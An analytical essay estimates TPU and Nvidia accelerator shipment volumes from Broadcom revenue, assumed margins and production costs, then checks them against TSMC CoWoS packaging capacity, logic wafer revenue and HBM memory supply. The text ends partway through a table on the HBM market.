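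Broadcom (2026) had AI revenue of $16.7 billion in its latest reported quarter, which ended on 2 August 2026. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said that XPUs were 73% of this, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). XPU revenue was therefore $12.2 billion. Using the usual share of 65% to 70% would have given $10.9 billion to $11.7 billion, and therefore too few chips. In the previous quarter, that share would have given too many chips, because networking was nearly 40% of AI revenue, according to VectorShift (2026).

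Tan also said that XPU "shipments" had grown more than 3.5 times in a year, almost certainly meaning revenue rather than the number of chips. XPU revenue grew 3.6 times over that year, from about $3.4 billion (65% of $5.2 billion). If the number of chips had grown as much, the average price would have stayed about the same, even though Google's orders had moved from the TPU v6e to the v7, which costs about three times as much.

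The last step is to remove revenue from chips that aren't TPUs, which Broadcom doesn't report separately. During the quarter, Broadcom delivered the v7 "in high volume" to Google and Anthropic. It also made its first shipments of the new TPU 8i (v8i), which count as TPUs, and of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which do not. Production shipments of Meta's new chip were not due until the following quarter. TPUs therefore probably made up most of XPU revenue, but the exact share is a guess. HSBC had estimated that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. This calculation assumes 85% for all TPUs, including Anthropic's, with a range of 75% to 95%. The central figure gives TPU revenue of $10.4 billion.

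### The production cost of a TPU v7

Epoch AI divides the cost of a TPU into four parts:

- The logic dies, whose cost depends on the price of a wafer and how many good dies it yields.
- HBM, whose cost is the number of gigabytes multiplied by the price per gigabyte.
- Packaging, which Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue and capacity.
- Auxiliary parts and work, such as power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

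Epoch AI puts the total production cost of the v7 at $4,600 to $5,500 but does not publish a figure for each part. The table below gives an illustrative breakdown that fits within that range. The memory line uses Google's specification of 192 gigabytes and a price of $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's general range of $10 to $20. The other three lines are assumptions. For example, an $18,000 wafer that yields enough good dies for 20 chips would give a logic cost of $900 per chip.

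| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | 192 GB × $15 | $2,880 |
| Logic dies | $18,000 ÷ 20 | $900 |
| Packaging | Assumed | $800 |
| Auxiliary parts and work | Assumed | $500 |
| Production cost | Sum of the four | $5,080 |
| Price to the buyer | $5,080 ÷ (1 − 0.60) | $12,700 |
| TPU revenue, quarter to August 2026 | $16.7B × 0.73 × 0.85 | $10.4B |
| Units, if every TPU was a v7 | $10.4B ÷ $12,700 | about 816,000 |

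The split of the $2,200 of other costs between logic, packaging and auxiliary parts does not affect the unit count, which depends only on the total. The memory price does matter, because each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $192 to the production cost and, at a 60% margin, $480 to the price. An increase from $10 to $20 per gigabyte would add $1,920 to the production cost, more than twice the width of Epoch AI's range for the whole chip. Epoch AI therefore presumably has a more precise memory price for this generation.

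The result is close to Epoch AI's figure of about 800,000 TPUs for July to September 2026, but only July falls within this Broadcom quarter. Broadcom expected its AI revenue to rise 30% to $21.7 billion in the next quarter, so the same assumptions would give a higher count for Epoch AI's months. The two estimates also depend on the same source of revenue data, so neither is an independent check on the other.

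Other analysts' prices are a better check. Epoch AI cites a semiconductor research firm whose estimates for the v5e, v5p and v6e ($3,000, $6,000 and $4,000) were close to Epoch's. But for the v7, the firm estimated $8,000, while another analyst estimated $13,000 and The Information reported $12,000. At $8,000 each, $10.4 billion would have bought about 1.3 million chips.

### Broadcom's margin

Broadcom doesn't disclose its margin on XPUs, and its comments on that margin have shifted. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom consistently said that they earned less than that. UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50% and said that AI chips would be "fairly consistent" with the rest of the semiconductor business, which Epoch AI takes to mean about 60% to 65%. Epoch AI's model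 uses a range of 50% to 65%.

Broadcom's accounts for the August quarter help to narrow this down. According to the transcript, the semiconductor segment's gross margin was 76%, but this looks like a slip for 67%, because the segment's operating margin was 61% and its operating expenses were 6% of revenue. The company-wide figures also imply 67% for chips, since Broadcom's overall gross margin was 75% and software, with $8.8 billion of revenue, earned 94%.

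XPUs brought in $12.2 billion of the segment's $20.8 billion in revenue. If Broadcom's other chips had margins of 70% to 80%, XPUs must have had a margin between 58% and 65%. For the XPU margin to be only 50%, the other chips would have needed a margin of about 91%, which is hard to believe. The bottom of Epoch AI's range therefore looks too low as an average for all XPUs. It could still be right for Google alone, since a customer that orders billions of dollars of chips a year may pay less than the others.

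The table shows how the count changes with the margin, keeping the cost at $5,080 and TPU revenue at $10.4 billion.

| Gross margin | Price per v7 | Units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $10,160 | 1.02 million |
| 55% | $11,290 | 0.92 million |
| 60% | $12,700 | 0.82 million |
| 65% | $14,510 | 0.71 million |

The estimated number of chips is proportional to one minus the margin, so it falls by 30% between the top and bottom rows. Varying the TPU share from 75% to 95% has a smaller effect, giving 720,000 to 912,000 chips, and Epoch AI's cost range gives 754,000 to 901,000.

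These figures all assume that Broadcom buys the memory and earns its usual margin on it. CRN reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers. If that were true of the HBM inside a TPU, the price would cover only the other $2,200 of costs, so it would be about $5,500 and the count would be 1.9 million. But Amie Thuener, Broadcom's finance chief, partly attributed its falling gross margin to the "increasing memory content" of XPUs, and memory that customers paid for separately would not lower Broadcom's margin. CRN is probably referring to the ordinary memory in servers.

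Alternatively, Broadcom might pass the HBM on at cost and earn a 60% margin on everything else. The price would then be about $8,400, close to the research firm's $8,000, but the margin on the whole chip would be only 39%, which is hard to reconcile with the August accounts.

### The mix of generations

Google has usually bought more than one kind of TPU at a time, so analysts also have to divide the revenue between generations. Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom makes one generation of cheaper inference chips (for running models) and one of larger training chips in parallel, and switches quickly from one generation to the next within each class. Epoch AI dates the switches by Google's announcements, because production starts before or around when Google offers a preview of a chip.

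This rule is less clear for the v7. Epoch AI classes it as a training chip that follows the v5p, but Tan describes it as optimised for inference. In its January 2026 revision, Epoch AI also describes production moving from the v6e to the v7. If the v7 replaces both older chips, few v6e chips should remain in the 2026 figures.

Epoch AI (2026) made that revision after expert feedback. It assumed faster switches to new generations, with the v5e gone by the end of 2024 and the v6e dominant by the first quarter of 2025. It also lowered Broadcom's margin, from 65–75% to 55–70% for fiscal 2023 and from 50–70% to 50–65% for later years. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5.28% and their total cost by 2.73%, but their computing power rose by 36%.

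The total cost hardly changed because Broadcom's revenue largely determines it. The number of units probably changed little because two effects partly cancelled out. Lower margins make each chip cheaper, but newer chips usually cost more. Computing power had no such offset. The table shows why, using Epoch AI's median prices and computing speeds to calculate what a billion dollars buys.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Chips per $1B | H100e per $1B |
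| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $3,389 | 295,000 | 41,000 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,704 | 370,000 | 73,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,022 | 166,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,059 | 246,000 | 229,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $11,737 | 85,000 | 199,000 |

The v6e costs 1.5 times as much as the v5e and is 4.7 times as fast, so moving a billion dollars from the v5e to the v6e reduces the number of chips by a third but triples the computing power. An analyst who gets the date of the switch wrong by a quarter or two will therefore make a moderate error in units and a large one in H100e. Epoch AI's revised estimates put the v6e at 28% of TPUs but 57% of TPU computing power in the last quarter of 2024.

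The size of the revision is a reason for caution about all the TPU compute figures. Google and Broadcom had disclosed nothing new about the mix, and Epoch AI says its estimates of the mix rely heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. Better information from experts could therefore change the total again.

Errors in the mix can, however, affect the unit count more than the computing power. The v6e and v7 provide similar computing power per dollar, but the v7 costs almost three times as much. If a fifth of TPU revenue in the August quarter came from the v6e instead of the v7, the unit count would rise 42%, from 816,000 to about 1.16 million, while computing power would rise only 5%, from 1.90 million to 1.99 million H100e. This error is small enough to ignore when estimating how much computing power Google bought, but not when estimating how many packages TSMC assembled.

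The v8i probably costs more than the v7, since Tan said it has more memory and bandwidth, but Epoch AI's table of costs stops at the v7. If the v8i accounted for 10% of TPU revenue and cost a quarter more than the v7, the estimated unit total would fall by only 2%. The effect will be larger in the quarter to November, when Broadcom expected to ship the v8i to Google in high volume.

### More customers, outside buyers and a second supplier

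Broadcom had three XPU customers in the summer of 2025 and six a year later. Each new customer makes it harder to estimate how much of the XPU revenue comes from TPUs. No disclosure like Meta's exists for OpenAI, which Tan expects to install 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027 and to become Broadcom's second-largest XPU customer in 2028. If the TPU share fell from 85% to 75% and an analyst kept using 85%, the TPU estimate would be 13% too high.

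Anthropic differs from Meta and OpenAI because the chips it buys from Broadcom are TPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tan had named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for Google's chips, and Tan says it will be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027. An analyst who subtracted Anthropic's orders along with Meta's and OpenAI's would therefore leave out a large number of TPUs. An analyst who started from an estimate of Google's share, such as HSBC's, would need to know whether it included Anthropic's orders. Google's capital spending is also a less useful comparison than it was in 2025, because it may not include chips that Broadcom sells to other companies.

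Anthropic's order also raises the problem that sales of whole servers inflate revenue per chip, as they do at Nvidia. AllMind AI's transcript of the September 2025 call describes the $10 billion order, whose buyer Tan had not yet named, as one for AI racks (the transcript has "regs") rather than bare chips. Racks contain other parts, and Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2025), summarizing the December 2025 call, says that system sales would dilute Broadcom's gross margin. If $3 billion of the August quarter's TPU revenue came from racks and a third of that paid for other parts, the count of 816,000 would be about 79,000 too high.

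The sums attached to these deals can be far larger than the value of the chips. In June 2026 Broadcom and its financial partners closed $35 billion of funding for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment. A v7 is rated at 960 watts, so a gigawatt could power at most about a million of them, even if none of it went to cooling or networking. That is more than $33,000 per chip, against an estimated price of $12,700. Broadcom hasn't said how much of the money will pay for TPUs, and dividing the full $35 billion by the chip price would greatly overstate the number of chips.

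Google has also begun to design TPUs with a second company, MediaTek, which is working on the v8t, the companion to Broadcom's v8i. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan as saying that Broadcom was shipping the v8i "ahead of the MediaTek version v8t", although work on the v8t had started earlier. Tan was making a point about a competitor, but his remark implies that the v8t had not yet shipped in volume, so it probably doesn't affect the August count.

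Once the v8t ships, Broadcom's accounts will no longer cover all TPUs. Analysts will have to repeat the calculation for MediaTek, separating its TPU revenue from its phone-chip revenue and estimating a new production cost and margin. Broadcom should remain a major supplier, since its long-term agreement with Google provides for tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year. But a count based on Broadcom alone could make TPU shipments appear to slow when Google had only moved some orders to MediaTek.

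## Wafers and packaging capacity as a ceiling

Estimates based on revenue depend on chip prices, which outsiders mostly have to guess. A ceiling based on factory capacity does not.

Each AI chip takes up part of two wafers, one for its logic dies and one for its packaging. The packaging wafer holds many interposers, thin layers that carry the wiring between the dies and the HBM stacks. TSMC mounts the tested dies and the memory on the interposers, cuts the interposers apart, and attaches each one to a substrate that connects the package to a circuit board. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Analysts measure packaging capacity in interposer wafers per month.

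The packaging ceiling for one customer is:

units ≤ packaging wafers × customer's share × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Yield is the fraction that works. The equivalent for logic wafers is:

units ≤ logic wafers × customer's share × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

Packaging yield appears in both because a failed package takes its logic dies with it.

### How many dies and packages fit on a wafer

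The H100's logic die has an area of 814 square millimetres, according to Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*. That is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 mm, which engineers call the reticle limit. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 87 such dies, but many of those at the edge would be incomplete. A common approximation allows for this:

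dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the usable wafer diameter and S is the area of one die. Epoch AI excludes 3 mm at the wafer's edge, so d is 294 mm, and the formula gives about 60 H100 dies. Epoch AI estimates die yields on advanced processes at 50% to 85%, with large dies near the low end of that range. At a 70% yield, a wafer provides 42 good dies. A Blackwell package needs two dies of roughly this size, so one logic wafer supplies 21 packages, or about 20 after a 5% packaging loss.

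Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by calculating the interposer area that the dies and memory stacks need, counting 11 by 11 mm for each stack, and then fitting as many interposers of that size as possible on a wafer. The table applies this method to two chips. The Blackwell layout is based on TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown that found two dies near the reticle limit and eight HBM stacks. The 2 mm allowance for gaps and edges is an assumption.

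| | H100 | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic dies | 1, about 26 × 31 mm | 2, up to 26 × 33 mm |
| Memory sites | 6 | 8 |
| Interposer, with 2 mm allowance | 50 × 35 mm | 57 × 54 mm |
| Packages per wafer in a regular grid | 28 | 16 |

The same packaging lines therefore produce over 40% fewer Blackwells than H100s. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) raised this concern before Blackwell went on sale. An analyst who kept using 28 packages per wafer for Blackwell would overestimate Nvidia's ceiling by 75%.

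The number of accelerators per wafer will fall further as packages grow. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm and newspaper, forecasts 26 million high-end AI accelerators for 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. It expects TSMC to package 85.8% of them and TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. That is about ten accelerators per wafer, but the actual figure must be higher because some of the wafers are for server CPUs.

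Very large packages also waste more of the wafer because the wafer is round, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). TSMC plans packages of 14 times the reticle size for 2028, according to chippub's *chips getting bigger and bigger*. At about 830 square millimetres per reticle, a square package of that size would be 108 mm on each side. A wafer has the area of six such packages, but not even four would fit on it. TSMC is developing rectangular panels to replace round wafers, and once it uses them, wafers per month will no longer be a natural unit of capacity.

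### A ceiling for Nvidia in 2025

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI uses outside estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and assumes steady growth in between. Packaging happens about two months before a chip is sold, so the chips Nvidia sold in its quarter to October 2025 would have been packaged from about June to August.

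Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share of the capacity at 58.5% for 2025, but it calculated that figure from its own estimate of the number of Nvidia chips, so a ceiling based on it would be mostly circular. A forecast of 63%, published at the end of 2024 by the newsletter SEMI VISION, does not have this problem.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly capacity, mid-July 2025 | 37,500 + 54% of (70,000 − 37,500) | 55,100 wafers |
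| Nvidia's share | × 63% | 34,700 wafers |
| Packages started | × 16 | 555,000 |
| Good packages | × 95% | 528,000 a month |
| Three months | × 3 | 1.58 million |

The 95% yield is deliberately generous. Epoch AI gives 95% to 99% for the older CoWoS-S process, used for Hopper, and assumes a lower yield for the newer CoWoS-L, used for Blackwell.

The revenue method gave about 1.05 million packages for the same quarter, so an estimate 50% higher would still fit under the ceiling. The ceiling also assumes that every Nvidia wafer carried Blackwells. If one wafer in five carried Hoppers, at 28 per wafer, the ceiling would rise to about 1.8 million. Even that ceiling would expose a large error. Under Nvidia's newer convention of counting each die as a GPU, 1.05 million packages are roughly two million GPUs, and an analyst who mistook those GPUs for packages would have more packages than the packaging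 lines could have produced.

### Logic wafers from TSMC's accounts

Unlike packaging capacity, advanced logic production leaves a trace in TSMC's quarterly accounts, since the company publishes each manufacturing process's share of wafer revenue. TSMC (2025) reported total revenue of $33.10 billion for the third quarter of 2025, with 3-nanometre processes providing 23% of wafer revenue and 5-nanometre processes 37%. (The 5 nm family includes the "4 nm" processes used for Blackwell.)

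The percentages apply to wafer revenue, which excludes packaging and some other services. Epoch AI's inputs imply wafer revenue of about $29 billion, or 88% of the total. The 5 nm family therefore earned $10.81 billion, which is about 617,000 wafers at Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 each. The $6.64 billion from 3 nm gives 332,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Applying the percentages to total revenue would overstate both counts by about 13%. Epoch AI then divides TSMC's wafer counts by its estimated 90% share of advanced production to get a world total.

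At 20 packages per wafer, 617,000 wafers would have been enough for more than 12 million Blackwells in a single quarter, about twelve times Nvidia's estimated sales. The logic ceiling is almost useless here unless an analyst also knows how many of those wafers TSMC sold to Nvidia.

Epoch AI's wafer count looks reasonable for 2025. Its quarterly totals for 3 nm are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, possibly because Epoch AI uses one price for every quarter and customer.

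That price may not hold for 2026. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) reports revenue of $46.72 billion, with 33% of wafer revenue from 3 nm. If wafers still made up 88% of revenue, 3 nm earned about $13.6 billion. At $20,000 each, that is 678,000 wafers, or 226,000 a month. But TrendForce cites an estimate by the brokerage Wedbush that TSMC was starting only 150,000 wafers of 3 nm a month in the first half of the year and would reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. For both the revenue and Wedbush's estimate to be right, the average wafer would have to sell for $25,000 to $30,000. SemiAnalysis's count for the end of 2025 implies about $21,000, and a rise that steep in nine months is hard to believe, so Wedbush's figure is probably too low as well.

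TSMC also publishes its total wafer shipments, which were 4.476 million for the quarter according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). This figure isn't enough to estimate AI chip output, because it covers every process and most of the wafers are made on older, cheaper ones.

Stored wafers also complicate estimates, because TSMC's wafer revenue in a given quarter can include silicon it made much earlier. In 2023, as Patel and colleagues describe, Nvidia ordered far more H100 wafers than TSMC could package. TSMC held them almost complete in a "die bank" and booked the revenue only when it finished them.

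### Where the capacity figures come from

The CoWoS figures in circulation come from newsletters, research firms, investment banks and the Taiwanese press, which often cite unnamed suppliers. Epoch AI credits SemiWiki, a semiconductor site, for all of its year-end figures, along with TrendForce for 2025 and DIGITIMES for 2026. The SemiWiki source is Nenni's forum post *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which reproduces an issue of SEMI VISION. The post's numbers for 2025 and 2026 were forecasts, marked with an "e" for estimate.

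SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) contains the same capacity ranges and customer shares, attributed to "industry insights". An analyst who found both pages might mistake one repeated estimate for two that agree.

Estimates for the end of 2025 are fairly close, ranging from 65,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. SEMI VISION forecast 65,000 to 75,000. DIGITIMES projected 88,000 for the end of 2026, a 26% increase, which implies about 70,000 a year earlier. Yahoo Finance's *Prediction* (2025), published that December, put capacity at the time at 75,000. TechPowerUp reported the highest figure, 80,000, from the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ.

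TSMC's revenue provides a rough check on these numbers. Management said advanced packaging was approaching 10% of revenue, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Ten per cent of that quarter's revenue is $3.3 billion, which would pay for about 65,000 wafers a month at the $17,000 per wafer that Epoch AI uses for CoWoS-L, or about 92,000 at the $12,000 it uses for CoWoS-S. Both are upper limits, because advanced packaging was still below 10% of revenue and includes other kinds of packaging besides CoWoS. Epoch AI's interpolation for the quarter, a little under 60,000 wafers a month, is consistent with them.

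Forecasts for the end of 2026 have moved much more. The table lists them roughly by date of publication. The Commercial Times figure comes via TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024), and the Economic Daily News figure via TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The bank estimates are as reported in iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*, Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026) and UDN's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠*.

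| Origin of estimate | Published | TSMC wafers per month, end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial Times | December 2024 | 90,000 |
| SEMI VISION | End of 2024 | 90,000–110,000 |
| DIGITIMES | 2025 | 88,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 120,000–130,000, raised from 100,000 |
| JPMorgan | January 2026 | 115,000 |
| Economic Daily News | June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| UBS | 2026 | 140,000, including Amkor |

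One of the newest estimates looks like an exception. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites over 106,000 wafers a month "in 2026", which may be an average for the year. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 140,000, the average would be 105,000.

Earlier forecasts have also been too low. In 2023 DIGITIMES expected about 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. The estimates that Epoch AI uses for that date are nearly twice as high. A ceiling based on an old forecast can therefore fall below actual production.

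The choice of forecast matters for Nvidia's quarter to October 2026, for which the revenue method gave a central estimate of 1.78 million packages and a high estimate of 2.22 million. Suppose Nvidia had 55% of TSMC's capacity and every wafer still held 16 packages. If TSMC was on course for 130,000 wafers a month by December, the quarter's ceiling was about 2.6 million, above both estimates. An analyst who used the DIGITIMES forecast of 88,000 instead would get a ceiling of 2.0 million and wrongly dismiss the high estimate as impossible.

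Figures for 2027 are about as scattered. UBS expects TSMC to have capacity for 180,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, while Tom's Hardware cites estimates of a 227,000 target. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported "market chatter" in July 2026 of 200,000 or more, and noted that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive. Capacity for the first half of 2027 therefore depends mostly on tools that TSMC had ordered by late 2026, so forecasts for the next few months should be more reliable than those for the end of the year.

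TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce, but it has not published the capacity itself. Five years at 80% is a 19-fold increase, so 180,000 wafers in 2027 would imply 9,500 in 2022, and 227,000 would imply 12,000. DIGITIMES reported 8,000 a month in 2023, which suggests a growth rate somewhat above 80%. TSMC's forecast is compatible with every 2027 figure above, so it doesn't help choose between them.

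### Packaging outside TSMC

Packaging lines outside TSMC now matter too. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). OSATs are companies that package and test chips for others. The largest outside suppliers of similar packaging are ASE, a Taiwanese company, and Amkor, an American one.

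Packaging firms other than TSMC had a small effect in 2025. DIGITIMES estimated that about 8% of high-end AI accelerators would use their CoWoS-like packaging. UBS expects ASE's capacity to grow from 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 70,000 at the end of 2027, and Amkor's to reach 20,000. DIGITIMES forecasts only 45,000 for ASE at the end of 2027. Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would supply 510,000 of Nvidia's 595,000 wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). On those figures, a ceiling based only on TSMC's lines would leave out 14% of Nvidia's supply.

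Adding up every company's capacity can overstate the total. CoWoS first mounts chips on an interposer wafer, then attaches the result to a substrate. ASE does some of the second stage for TSMC, so adding that work to TSMC's own capacity counts the same packages twice. UBS avoids this by comparing the companies on the first stage only.

Much of the new outside capacity will not produce AI accelerators either. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor to need 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, mainly because of two server CPUs, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera. CPUs are also taking up more of TSMC's lines. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports estimates that AMD's wafers will rise from about 130,000 to 530,000 in a year, partly because of Venice. An analyst who assumed that all 530,000 wafers were for GPUs would set the ceiling on AMD's GPU output far too high.

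Intel's competing process, EMIB, places small silicon bridges inside the substrate and needs no large interposer. DIGITIMES reports that Amazon plans to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google for the TPU v9 a year later. Analysts convert EMIB capacity into CoWoS-equivalent wafers to add it to other packaging capacity. UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* cites estimates of 15,000 to 20,000 of these equivalent wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. These figures are less certain than a count of actual wafers because the conversion depends on an assumed package size.

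### When the ceiling is tight

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 10% of the world's advanced logic production. Most of the difference arises because the logic industry is much larger than the packaging industry. With a 70% die yield, one logic wafer supplies enough dies for 21 Blackwells, which take up 1.3 packaging wafers. In mid-2025, packaging lines could therefore handle about 42,000 logic wafers a month, while TSMC was shipping more than 300,000. Phones and computers used much of the rest, and Apple alone probably bought more 3 nm wafers than the four AI chip designers combined.

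The packaging figure changed during the period:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity used by the four designers |
| --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 98% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% |
| Q2 2025 | 83% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% |

In the first quarter of 2025, the ceiling was only 1% above Epoch AI's estimate of production, so the four designers could hardly have made more chips than estimated if Epoch AI's capacity figure was right. By the fourth quarter, the gap had grown to about 19%. TSMC had expanded quickly, and memory had become the tighter limit.

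These percentages are less precise than they look. Each divides an estimate of chips produced by an estimate of capacity, so 99% may mean that the lines were full, that Epoch AI's chip count is slightly high or that its capacity figure is slightly low. Epoch AI calls that quarter "fragile" because in many of its simulation's random draws the designers used more capacity than existed. Its annual totals are steadier, and for 2025 as a whole the simulated chance of designers exceeding capacity is about zero.

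Spare packaging capacity can also be of a type that a given chip doesn't use. Epoch AI cites reports that in mid-2025 unsold stock was building up in CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L remained short for Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* reported that Nvidia was already moving its own capacity from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L, but until such a conversion is complete, a ceiling based on total capacity is too high for Blackwell. Testing can also limit output. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, and that a Rubin may take up to seven times as long.

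Epoch AI also published a version with slightly different results, in which the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and about 12% of advanced logic. The two versions assume similar numbers of wafers in AI chips, but this one compares them with supply from an earlier period, when capacity was smaller. For logic, it assumes 16 weeks between wafer and sale instead of 10.

Logic capacity has become tighter since then. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm lines were both short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. AI chips are moving to 3 nm, where they compete directly with phone processors. Adding logic capacity also increases the demand for packaging. TSMC decided to add 20,000 wafers a month of 3 nm capacity for Nvidia's Rubin, which would need about 26,000 packaging wafers a month if Rubin were the size of Blackwell. After that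 decision, Morgan Stanley raised its CoWoS estimate by 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month.

The logic ceiling can be too loose to be useful even during a shortage. A month's output of 180,000 wafers would be enough for 3.6 million chips of Blackwell's size, twice Nvidia's estimated sales for a whole quarter. To get a tight bound, an analyst would need to know how many of those wafers go to Apple and other customers.

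### How the estimates compare

Epoch AI compares its wafer estimates with those of JP Morgan and a few others. The table adds the shares from Nenni's SemiWiki post.

| Customer and year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | – |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 377,000 (59%) | – | 63% (SemiWiki) |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | – |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 (8.6%) | 52,000 | 8% (SemiWiki) |
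| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000, all Broadcom | – |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 (13%) | 96,000, all Broadcom | 80,000 (Global Semi Research); 13%, all Broadcom (SemiWiki) |

The Nvidia and AMD figures agree to within about 10%. SEMI VISION supplied both the SemiWiki shares and most of the capacity figures in Epoch AI's model, so the match in shares is weaker evidence than the match with JP Morgan.

Google's numbers are harder to compare. JP Morgan's wafer figures cover all of Broadcom's chips, including those for Meta, which may explain why they are higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI treats SemiWiki's 13% as confirmation of its own 13% for Google, but SemiWiki's figure also covers all of Broadcom. If Broadcom's other customers used any CoWoS wafers, SemiWiki's figure for Google alone would be below 13%.

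The gap between estimates is larger for Nvidia in 2025. UBS forecast that Nvidia would need 678,000 wafers in 2026, almost 40% more than in 2025, according to Wccftech (2025). That implies about 485,000 wafers in 2025, which is 108,000 more than Epoch AI's estimate. The extra wafers would be enough for 1.6 million Blackwells. UBS may be counting wafers from other packagers or orders that TSMC had not yet filled, but neither clearly explains the whole difference.

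Forecasts of Nvidia's wafers for 2026 differ even more. Morgan Stanley's 595,000 is the lowest. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000. At 16 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, the gap between 595,000 and 850,000 wafers is 3.9 million chips, more than Nvidia sells in two quarters at the rate estimated for October 2026.

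## Memory supply as a second ceiling

TSMC can't start packaging a chip until its HBM stacks have arrived, so the supply of memory also caps the number of chips. Analysts usually measure HBM in dollars, because memory makers disclose revenue more often than gigabytes:

units ≤ HBM market × customer's share × packaging yield ÷ (gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte)

When a package fails, its memory is lost along with its logic dies. Unlike a ceiling based on wafers, the memory ceiling depends on the price of memory, which is set in private contracts.

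### Sizing the market

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies, the same basic technology as a computer's ordinary working memory. The three companies don't consistently report HBM revenue separately from other DRAM revenue.

Micron put the whole HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. For individual quarters, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share, taken from the market research firm Counterpoint Research. SK hynix said HBM was about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron said its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in the quarter to February 2025 and was nearly $2 billion two quarters later. Samsung's sales enter the estimate mainly through the Counterpoint shares.

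An error in the estimated market share matters more for a small supplier. If Micron earned $2 billion and had 20% of the market, the market was worth $10 billion, but at 25% it was worth $8 billion. For a supplier with half the market, the same five-point error would change the estimate of the market's size by about a tenth.

| Estimated HBM market | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
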